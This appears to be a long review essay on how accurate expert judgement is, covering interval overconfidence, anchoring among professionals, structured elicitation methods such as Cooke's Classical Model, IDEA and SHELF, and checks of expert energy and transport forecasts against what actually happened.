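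Most participants in these experiments were students answering questions on subjects they did not know well. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts and novices. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges on 40 quantities. Half the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. This design separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age.

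On questions that asked for a percentage, people's ranges contained the truth 44% of the time in their own subject and 41% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts knew more, and the middle of their ranges lay closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which cancelled out the gain. If someone's typical error and the width of their ranges both halve, their ranges contain the truth just as often as before. On questions that asked for a quantity, experts' ranges were no narrower than novices' and contained the truth somewhat more often, 43% of the time against 36%.

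An expert's range is therefore more useful than a novice's, because it is closer to the truth and often narrower, but it deserves about as little trust as the novice's when presented as a 90% range. If errors follow a bell curve and all ranges are equally wide, raising a hit rate of 44% to 90% would require ranges almost three times as wide. Clients may not realise how often experts' ranges miss the truth. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for percentages, the students expected experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

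The questions still differed from professional work, since few technology professionals estimate industry statistics as part of their job. McKenzie and colleagues cite other studies that came closer. Russo and Schoemaker questioned professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own fields, and their 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. Önkal and colleagues had experts and well-informed novices forecast exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The experts made better point forecasts, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Auditors in a study by Tomassini and colleagues did far better, with 98% ranges that contained 93% of the true account balances. However, the researchers had given them detailed training in probability, so their auditing experience may not have been the cause.

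People may also give narrow ranges because they want to be informative. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000–$520,000, even though it misses the price, over one of $200,000–$800,000, which is too wide to be useful. Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, treat a range as a message that has to be informative as well as accurate. An expert who gives a narrow range for this reason may be well aware of how little they know. But misunderstood instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when McKenzie and colleagues told participants to expect about four misses in 40 questions, the participants still missed about 24. Whatever the cause, a manager who takes such a range literally will plan for too few possibilities.

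### Anchoring in estate agents, lawyers and software developers

Specialists are also influenced by anchors in their own field. In a 1987 experiment that Plous describes, Northcraft and Neale had dozens of estate agents each inspect one of two houses in Tucson, Arizona. Each agent had 20 minutes at the property and a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use, including recent sales nearby. Packets for the same house differed only in the listing price. For a house appraised at $135,000, agents who saw the lowest listing price, $119,900, valued it at $114,204 on average, and those who saw the highest, $149,900, valued it at $128,754 on average. Only about one in ten agents mentioned the listing price among their three main considerations.

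Some of this movement may have been reasonable, since a seller's price can carry information about a house. Most of it came from the lowest listing price. Agents who saw a listing price of $129,900 gave an average value of $126,772, and a further $20,000 on the listing price added only about $2,000 to their valuation. In a later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019) found an anchoring index of 0.67 for estate agents and 0.86 for students, so expertise seems to have reduced the effect without removing it.

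In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) used an anchor that could not carry any information. Legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. Their sentences averaged 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9.

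*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) reports the experiment closest to project forecasting. Software professionals at a seminar estimated how long a system would take to build. One group read that the customer thought 1,000 hours reasonable, another read the same about 50 hours, and a control group read nothing about the customer's view. Both anchored groups also read that the customer knew very little about the work involved and that the customer's figure should not affect their estimates. The average estimate was 555 hours with the high anchor, 456 with no anchor and 99 with the low anchor. Most participants said the number had not influenced them at all.

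| Experiment | Anchors | Average estimates | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcraft and Neale, estate agents | $119,900 and $149,900 | $114,204 and $128,754 | 0.49 |
| Englich and colleagues, legal professionals | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 0.42 |
| Jørgensen, software professionals | 50 and 1,000 hours | 99 and 555 hours | 0.48 |

In the software experiment, the low anchor shifted the average estimate much more than the high anchor did, although the indices were similar. The high anchor raised the average by 99 hours compared with the control group, while the low anchor reduced it by 357. If this holds more widely, clients who hope for a cheap project will distort estimates more than clients who expect an expensive one.

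Material that doesn't suggest an answer can also shift estimates. In one of Jørgensen's experiments, software engineering students estimated 117 hours from a one-page specification and 173 hours from the same text spread over seven pages with wider margins and larger type. In another, professionals estimated 20 hours from a plain specification and 39 hours when it also contained irrelevant details, such as a description of the users' other desktop programs. *The Impact of Irrelevant Information on Estimates of Software Development Effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2008) reports that irrelevant information increased professionals' estimates in all three of its experiments. A longer specification usually describes a bigger job, so these people may have relied on a cue that normally works, as Gigerenzer's theory would suggest.

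Few people notice when an anchor influences them, so asking experts whether one has affected their estimates is a poor safeguard. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2008), in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort*, found that formal estimation models and better selection of estimators helped but did not eliminate the problem. They recommend that estimators never see the misleading material.

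### Which anchoring effects hold up

The basic anchoring effect has held up when other laboratories repeated the experiments, unlike many findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions in a project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people, and found larger effects than the original study had.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, is the most comprehensive review and combines 2,601 effect sizes. On average, high and low anchors moved estimates apart by 0.825 standard deviations. If the estimates follow bell-shaped distributions, a random person shown the high anchor would give a higher estimate than a random person shown the low one about 72% of the time. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, but the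 effect remained large after they corrected for it.

Results varied widely around the average, and around 94% of that variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The effect was weaker or absent when people saw a number without comparing it with the quantity, when the number measured something else, and when it was obviously random. The wheel of fortune is thus a poor guide to the typical effect. Anchors work more reliably when they are in the right units and someone has put them forward as a possible answer, as with a client's budget or last year's forecast. These anchors are also the most likely to contain real information, which makes it harder to tell how much of the shift is a mistake.

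A random number can have only a small effect on researchers' judgements. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, asked 12,041 scientists to rate, on a scale from 1 to 100, papers they had cited. Some first said whether their rating would be above or below a random access code, and the code had a small but statistically significant effect. In an earlier study by the same group, scientists had only typed in the code, and it had no detectable effect. Citation counts, which are at least relevant to quality, had scarcely any effect in the new study, though they had appeared to matter in the earlier one. Fewer than 3% of the scientists contacted for the new study took part.

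Evidence on who resists anchors is less settled. In *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, Schley and Weingarten also report a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Knowledge of the subject affected anchoring, as it had in the combined studies, but payment did not. This is some reason to expect specialists to do better than students. However, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, used more than 50,000 anchored estimates to show that most tests of individual susceptibility are too inconsistent to rank people, so an organisation could not use them to select experts who resist anchors. In their 2021 meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found signs of publication bias and thought it too early to call the effect robust.

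### Why the laboratory index does not give the effect at work

Random assignment can show that an anchor affects people's estimates, but the measured size of the effect depends partly on the experimenter's choice of anchors. If Jørgensen had used a high anchor of 10,000 hours and the average estimate had stayed at 555, the index would have fallen from 0.48 to 0.05, even though the professionals' estimates would have been just as far apart. A company therefore cannot use an index of 0.48 to correct its own forecasts.

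Jørgensen regards experiments in artificial settings as a way to prove that an effect exists, and field experiments as the way to measure its size. His laboratory participants had little time, worked alone and could follow their usual procedures only to some extent, and some may have lacked the right expertise. When he later hired 46 companies to make estimates at their normal pace, a low anchor still had a large effect, though smaller than in the laboratory. *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (Gren and Berntsson Svensson, 2021) reports a similar result from six experiments with 461 students and professionals. Specifications that included features marked as no longer needed raised estimates in every experiment, but by less in the field than among students.

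Other features of working life could make anchoring stronger. A project manager may hear the same budget at every meeting from someone who can cancel the contract, while a seminar participant sees a customer's figure once and never meets the customer. The manager's bias towards that figure would then be partly motivational, and an experiment with an anonymous customer leaves out that motive.

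## Structured elicitations scored on questions with known answers

Unlike most participants in laboratory studies, the specialists in a structured elicitation estimate quantities that a government or company needs for a decision. If the analysts also include seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn, they can measure bias in the same people whose judgements they intend to use, with questions in the same format.

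### From choosing experts to a combined answer

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the Great Lakes of North America by Rothlisberger and colleagues, who wanted to estimate the damage that invasive species carried in by ships had done to fishing, wildlife watching and water supplies. They could not measure this directly, because nobody can observe what the lakes would have been like without ocean-going ships.

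The researchers looked for experts by searching the scientific literature and asking senior colleagues for recommendations, and nine people took part. The 41 target questions included the size of the commercial fish catch in 2025, with and without the invaders. The 13 seed questions were about the lakes in 2006, such as the weight of that year's commercial catch. Government agencies had not yet published the 2006 figures, so the experts could not look them up.

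In studies like this, experts usually give a 5th percentile, a 50th percentile (the median) and a 95th percentile for each question. They think the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first value, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. The outer two values bound a 90% credible interval, and the median serves as a best guess.

Recruiting experts by reputation is convenient but does little to improve accuracy. Colson and Cooke report that Burgman and colleagues reviewed six expert panels in 2011 and found that experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend choosing people with varied knowledge and backgrounds instead. The usual advice is to use four to ten experts. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can distort the average, and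 beyond 12, each extra person adds very little.

Before the elicitation, one or two specialists who will not take part should test the questions for ambiguities. The experts then usually practise giving percentiles. Alpert and Raiffa's results with students suggest that practice with feedback should help, but Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study that shows this for structured elicitations.

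### The Classical Model, IDEA and SHELF

Decision makers usually want one distribution for each quantity, so somebody has to combine the experts' answers. Three widely used protocols do this differently: the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework).

| | Classical Model | IDEA | SHELF |
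|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private | Private | Private |
| Discussion | Brief, to clarify the questions | After the first estimates | After the first estimates |
| Final judgement | The first estimates | A second round of private estimates | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Method of combining | Average weighted by scores on seed questions | Average with equal or score-based weights | Agreement, or an average if the group cannot agree |
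| Seed questions | Required | Optional | Not part of the protocol |

The Classical Model, IDEA and SHELF all start with private estimates so that a dominant personality cannot sway the others early on. Experts in the Classical Model never revise their answers, which keeps them more independent but prevents them from correcting a mistake after hearing a colleague's evidence. IDEA allows such corrections in a second round, and analysts can compare the two rounds. In SHELF, experts give their final judgement only as a group, so analysts cannot tell whether any individual improved.

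Few researchers have tested the protocols against known answers. According to Hanea and colleagues, experts in several IDEA studies mostly stayed close to their first estimates and changed them only when they heard good reasons. Discussion improved some individual judgements and usually improved the group's. They cite one small test of SHELF, by Williams and colleagues, in which three experts did better as a group than they had alone. Hanea and colleagues know of no comparison of the protocols large enough to show which is best.

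IDEA also asks for ranges differently. In a three-step question, the expert gives a low value, a high value and a best guess for a fixed level of confidence, such as 80%. In a four-step question, no level is fixed, and the expert also states how likely the range is to contain the truth. Analysts can then rescale the ranges to a common confidence level. If an expert gives a best guess of 50 and is 60% confident that the truth lies between 40 and 60, the usual method multiplies each half of the range by 90/60 to get a 90% range of 35 to 65.

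Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step format in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, with 79 epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists across three studies. Overall, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, so they were still too narrow. In the two studies that compared formats, four-step questions produced less overconfidence, but the samples were so small that the true benefit could be anything from negligible to large. The format is easy to adopt, and it may work because it lets people give a range narrow enough to be informative and then admit that they are not very sure of it.

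### The statistical accuracy score

The Classical Model uses the whole pattern of an expert's answers to the seed questions, as well as how often the ranges contain the truth. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into these intervals in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Analysts compare *p* with the observed shares, *s*, using a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

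*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

An interval that contains no true values adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the expert answers *n* questions and the true values fall into the intervals independently, with probabilities *p*. Then 2*nI*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which shows how often a mismatch of any given size would arise by chance. The statistical accuracy score is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is very unlikely to explain the expert's errors.

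For example, take an expert who answers ten questions. Three true values fall below the 5th percentile, two between the 5th and the 50th, two between the 50th and the 95th, and three above the 95th. Then

*I* = 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.751,

and 2 × 10 × 0.751 ≈ 15.0, which gives a score of about 0.002. The table compares this expert with three others. Its last column gives the exact chance of so large a mismatch, found by adding up the probabilities of all the possible sets of counts that fit at least as badly.

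| True values in the four intervals | 2*nI* | Score from the chi-square curve | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 16.0 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

The expert in the last row gave ranges that always contained the true value, but their best guesses were always too low. The score therefore detects consistent underestimation or overestimation as well as overconfidence, while the expert's 100% hit rate would not have revealed the low guesses.

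With only ten questions, the chi-square curve is a rough approximation, close enough for the bad scores in the table but well off for the good ones. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In their example, two experts answer ten questions almost identically, but one expert's best guess is exactly right on four of them. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83 because of how the method counts exact matches.

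Analysts usually call an expert statistically accurate if the score is above 0.05. This is a lenient standard with ten questions. An expert passes with a score of 0.10 when two true values fall below their 90% ranges and two fall above, even though the ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. Adding questions makes the test stricter, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when time allows.

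### How well the experts did

Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts, in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, passed even this lenient test by scoring above 0.05 for statistical accuracy. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Roughly a fifth of the panels had no statistically accurate member, but about two-thirds had at least two.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, used a larger set of 49 studies, which extends a database begun at Delft University of Technology. The set contains 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts on 580 seed questions. The true values clustered in the lowest and highest percentiles of the experts' distributions, as they would if the ranges were too narrow. If the experts had been well calibrated, the values would have been spread evenly across the percentiles. Specialists in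 volcanoes, ice sheets and food safety thus make the same kind of error in their own fields as business students make on general knowledge questions.

However, the 6,761 forecasts are far from independent, because members of a panel often miss in the same direction. Nane and Cooke illustrate this with a 2018 study of ice sheets, in which 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. On one question, the truth lay at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of the 20 experts. Averaging their best guesses could not have corrected this error, because almost everyone had guessed too low.

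Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found across 40 panels that whether a best guess was too high or too low depended more on the question than on the expert, but whether a range contained the truth depended more on the expert. This suggests that overconfidence varies from person to person, so choosing different experts may reduce it. Guessing too high or too low seems to come largely from beliefs shared across the field, so choosing other experts from that field would do less to correct it.

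Closely related questions can also make an expert's score too low, because the chi-square calculation treats the answers as independent. If five questions all depend on how fast the same glacier moves, the calculation may count one mistake as five, so seed questions need to cover different parts of the subject.

### Weighting experts by their scores

The Classical Model also uses the scores to weight the experts. Each expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, which is generally higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight, and analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score. In a typical panel, information scores differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges cannot make up for poor accuracy.

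In the Great Lakes study, only two of the nine experts received any weight. The expert with the highest information score had the lowest accuracy score, about two in a billion. The weighted combination had an accuracy score of 0.93, while an equal-weight average of all nine experts scored 0.044. But this comparison favours the weighted version, because the researchers used the same 13 answers to set the weights and to test them.

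In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether the weights would do as well on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and tested the combination on the missing question. Weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke (2017) recount the dispute in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

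Cooke objects that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighting experts by performance. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. The coin then lands heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight and their combined forecast gives each side a 50% chance. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining results four times as well as the second's and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast now gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the tail that was removed.

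Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every such split. These weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies and found that they beat equal weights in 42.

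The score-weighted combinations won because their ranges were narrower. On the test questions in the 49 studies, they averaged an accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated judge would average about 0.5, so both did well. In the 2017 analysis, the score-weighted combinations had about twice the information score of the equal-weight ones, which corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide. Equal weights may therefore suit a decision maker who mainly fears surprises, and score weights one who needs a narrower range to choose between options.

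A study with ten seed questions leaves only two for each test, too few to judge accuracy well. The weights can also be unstable. In the ice sheet study, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the total. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weighting looked better than equal weighting on the full set of questions but scored less than half as well on the test questions. Performance weighting worked best in panels with at least one very accurate expert. Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who judge success mainly by the Classical Model's own combination of accuracy and information.

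### The random expert test

Weighting experts by their scores is pointless if those scores differ only by luck. To test whether they do, Cooke and colleagues took each panel's answers to each seed question and randomly reassigned them among a set of imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times. If the real differences were only luck, scores in the real panels should look like those in the shuffled ones.

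By chance alone, the average accuracy score in a real panel should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts who did well on some questions tended to do well on others, and those who did badly on some tended to do badly on others. The researchers estimated that luck alone could still explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

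This is strong evidence that the scores measure a stable trait in each expert, at least for the length of an elicitation. The trait may be knowledge, or simply a habit of giving wide or narrow ranges, but it differs from skill at making best guesses. Nane and Cooke identified the expert in each panel whose best guesses had the smallest average percentage error, and half of these experts had accuracy scores of about 0.02 or less. A manager who needs a single figure might therefore do best to consult a different expert from a manager who needs a reliable range.

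### Averaging best guesses or distributions

The way analysts combine experts' answers can matter more than the weights they use. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles at the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, a range as narrow as either expert's that contains nothing either considered likely. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution that covers both experts' ranges. In 18 of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, the combination that averaged percentiles scored below 0.05 for accuracy. The lowest score for an equal-weight average of distributions was 0.04.

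Combining experts' distributions can also give a better single estimate than averaging their medians. In an elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of their combined distributions were close to 200, with or without weighting by score. Across 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as the equal-weight distribution did, and 1.65 times as large as the score-weighted one did. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

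Cooke (2025) attributes the poor results of averaging best guesses to fat tails, meaning that huge errors occur often enough to dominate any average. He analysed 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts and measured each error as a percentage of the true value. The average error did not stabilise as he included more forecasts, because ever larger errors kept appearing. Averaging a panel's best guesses gave a mean error barely smaller than that of a randomly chosen expert. Larger panels also tended to have larger errors.

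The error measure partly explains this. If the true value is 10, a forecast of 0 is off by 100% and a forecast of 10,000 is off by 99,900%, so a few large overestimates of small quantities can dominate the results. In one case, the true value was tiny and the panel's average was off by eight orders of magnitude. Panels of different sizes also answered different questions, so the comparison does not show that adding experts to a given panel would make it less accurate.

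Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, uses simulated data to show that averages of fat-tailed samples may never converge. He concludes that analysts should combine experts' probability distributions and never their point forecasts. Analysts can follow this advice however they weight the experts. Cooke also finds that when experts give distributions, larger and more diverse panels are more statistically accurate.

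### From seed questions to the target question

Skill on seed questions may not carry over to the target questions if they differ too much. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found in 1988 that experts did no better than other people on almanac questions, and that their results did not predict their performance in their own field. The form of the question matters too. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving percentiles tended to do worse at judging how strongly two quantities vary together.

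The best seed questions ask for forecasts on the same subject as the target question, with answers that will be known soon after the elicitation. Analysts often have to use questions that don't meet this standard. Hanea and Nane describe an elicitation about a parasite that had recently started infecting a new species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. An expert who knows both well may still be wrong about the new combination if the oyster has no resistance to the new parasite.

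The gap is likely to be wider under deep uncertainty. The solar experts of 2007 could have forecast the next year's module prices as seed questions, but those prices depended heavily on a temporary silicon shortage, while prices in 2030 would depend on decades of improvements in manufacturing. An expert could understand one of these influences well and the other badly.

Researchers have hardly ever been able to check this directly. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of the 45 Classical Model studies in the original database, and in none of the 33 that followed. The Great Lakes experts' forecasts for 2025 have now come due, so researchers can in principle check those for the real lakes, but they can never check those for lakes without invasive species. The damage estimate depends on the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

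## Expert panels on energy and transport technology compared with outcomes

Researchers can now compare some long-range expert forecasts of energy costs and transport technologies with what happened, because the forecast dates have passed. These forecasts answered target questions, which analysts put to experts because data were scarce. Researchers can therefore check accuracy on target questions directly, without assuming that skill on seed questions, whose answers analysts already know, carries over to them.

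### Energy costs in 2019

Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. They also generated forecasts from four statistical models, starting from various past years. Some models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Others used Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

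Wright's law is the usual form of the experience curve. If the cost is *C*₀ when cumulative production is *x*₀, then at production *x* it is

*C* = *C*₀(*x*/*x*₀)ᵇ

and each doubling reduces the cost by a share of 1 − 2ᵇ, known as the experience rate. For an experience rate of 20%, *b* is about −0.32, and a tenfold increase in production brings the cost down to 48% of its starting value. If production doubles every three years, this is the same as Moore's law with costs falling by about 7% a year. The laws give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down, for example because a government starts to subsidise it.

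The forecasts covered at most ten years, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the climate research centre CMCC's summary of the study. The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about nine in ten should have contained the 2019 cost. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both experts and models were too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies, social pressures and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

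The researchers do not conclude that models are generally better than experts, because the comparison covers few technologies and some experts' ranges did contain the outcome. The choice of technologies may also exaggerate how pessimistic experts are. The comparison required both an earlier forecast and an observed cost, so it left out technologies that never reached the market, including any that experts had been too optimistic about.

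Models also depend on judgement, so an analyst cannot avoid deep uncertainty simply by replacing experts with a formula. For example, the analyst must decide whether similar technologies share an experience curve. Suppose manufacturers have built one gigawatt of each of two types of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water, and then build two more gigawatts of the first type. If both types share a curve with a 20% rate, total production has doubled and both become 20% cheaper. If each has its own curve, production of the first type has tripled, so it becomes 30% cheaper and the other's cost does not change. *The structure of technological learning* shows that such choices can change electrolyser forecasts substantially even when the experience rate stays the same.

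### How large an ordinary error is

A large miss is not necessarily a sign of bias, because even a good method makes large errors over ten years. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to estimate how errors grow with time. They modelled the logarithm of cost as falling by a fixed average amount each year, plus a random shock. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*. If an analyst estimates the trend from *m* years of data and forecasts *t* years ahead, the variance of the error is

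*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from error in the estimated trend, which adds to the forecast error every year. With *K* = 0.1 and ten years of data, the standard deviation is about 0.10 one year ahead and 0.45 ten years ahead. A 90% range for the ten-year forecast would run from about half to about twice the central estimate.

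Under these assumptions, an expert whose median forecast was twice the actual cost made a large but not extraordinary error. An expert who gave a ten-year range of 20% either side of the median was overconfident unless they had much better information than the trend. The width of the range is therefore often more revealing than the error in the median.

### Who answers, and how the researchers ask

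Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, examined what makes ranges wide or narrow. They pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power and carbon capture. They measured the width of each range as

(90th percentile − 10th percentile) ÷ median.

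An expert with a median of 10 cents and a range of 7 to 14 cents has a width of 0.7.

After adjusting for the technology, the experts' backgrounds and the assumed level of research funding, they found that ranges from face-to-face interviews were 33% wider than those from online or postal surveys. This gap appeared even though experts in one online survey, on nuclear power, were trained to avoid overconfidence, gave the extreme values before the median, and were told to imagine how the truth could fall outside their range. Interviews may produce wider ranges because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions and challenge quick answers. Bistline (2013), in *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations*, also concluded from an elicitation on gas turbines that face-to-face interviews may be important for reducing overconfidence.

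But nobody had randomly assigned the experts to interviews or surveys. Nemet and colleagues acknowledge that people willing to do a long interview may already be more aware of what could happen, and they suggest testing this in an experiment.

The experts' backgrounds mattered less consistently. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than industry experts, mainly because of nuclear power. European experts gave ranges 12% narrower than American experts, mainly because of biofuels. Choosing only the groups that give wider ranges would exclude people with useful knowledge, so Nemet and colleagues recommend a mixed panel.

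Widening a range improves it only if it was too narrow, and these forecasts were for 2030. The 2019 results suggest that many such ranges were too narrow, but widening them by a third might not be enough. McKenzie and colleagues found a 44% hit rate for people's ranges in their own subjects. If errors follow a bell curve, making those ranges a third wider would raise the hit rate to only about 56%.

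Interviewed experts gave wider ranges because their best-case costs were lower, not because their worst-case costs were higher. Most of the costs that Meng and colleagues checked fell faster than expected, so interviews may have widened the ranges in the right direction. They would help less with a technology whose costs unexpectedly rose.

### Delphi forecasts of transport technology

Japan has the longest record of large expert surveys on technology, and has regularly used the Delphi method for them since the 1970s. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This is meant to let them learn from one another without deferring to a dominant colleague.

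HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* describes a 2026 study in which Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues evaluated several of these surveys. The study covers 647 observations on 167 topics, from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles. Only about 25% of the forecasts came true, and those for aviation and rail were the least accurate.

Experts' forecasts were least accurate for technologies at the middle stages, when companies were first introducing them or making early improvements. They were much more accurate for technologies still in research and for those already spreading. The researchers connect the lower accuracy at the middle stages with poor medium-term forecasts. At those stages several similar technologies may work, and it is hard to tell which will succeed commercially, as with battery and hydrogen cars.

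Fye and colleagues (2013) made a broader comparison of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that forecasts were more accurate over shorter periods and when forecasters used quantitative methods. This is compatible with the transport results because a technology's maturity is different from the length of the forecast period. A well-developed railway system can still take decades to build, while a new kind of sensor may reach the market within a few years.

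The 25% figure does not measure calibration, because a forecast that something will happen by a certain date carries no stated probability. The figure also depends on what counts as success. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) found that about 70% of topics from Japan's first five surveys, across all fields, had come true at least partly by the ninth survey. Roughly 20 years after each survey, 28% of topics from the first and 10% from the fifth had come true in full. Including partial successes raises these figures to 64% and 68%. Experts therefore appear to have become much worse if only full successes count, but slightly better if partial ones are included.

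In the transport surveys, accuracy was 26.4% in the first round of questions and 23.4% in the second, which is meant to improve the forecasts. This is weak evidence that the second round did harm, because with about 320 independent forecasts in each round, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Maibakh suggests that feedback can push experts to conform and give up unusual but correct views.

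Researchers disagree on whether a second Delphi round brings experts' opinions closer together. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025) examined five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*. Ratings of each topic's importance shifted systematically in the second round, and in most cases they became more spread out. But Yokoo and Koshiba, analysing Japan's tenth survey in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repetition did make opinions converge, especially on timing. Experts may find it easier to agree on a date than on a topic's importance, but their agreement does not make the date correct.

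Choosing the most knowledgeable experts may not reduce optimism. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasting methods for health technologies, cites Tichy's analysis of Delphi surveys from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998). Tichy found that experts who rated their own knowledge highest tended to be more optimistic than those who rated it somewhat lower. Curtright and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind among their 18 solar specialists.

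Experts overestimated progress in transport and underestimated it in energy. Case-based judgement could produce both errors, because many of the transport ideas never succeeded, whereas all six energy technologies reached the market. However, the experts in each field may also have been surprised by the same events, for reasons unrelated to how they reason.

### One surprise shared by a hundred experts

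An expert's error on a forecast has three parts: a bias that recurs from one forecast to the next, a surprise that affects everyone forecasting the same outcome, and a part specific to that expert. Adding experts helps average out only the third part. If a government unexpectedly pays for a huge expansion of solar power, a hundred experts may all overestimate the cost of solar, and their errors would look the same as if they shared a pessimistic bias.

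Statisticians can express this as an effective number of observations. If *n* experts have equally variable errors, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. For 100 experts, this is about nine when the correlation is 0.1, two when it is 0.5, and barely more than one when it is 0.9. High correlations are plausible here, given Cooke's evidence that members of a panel often miss in the same direction.

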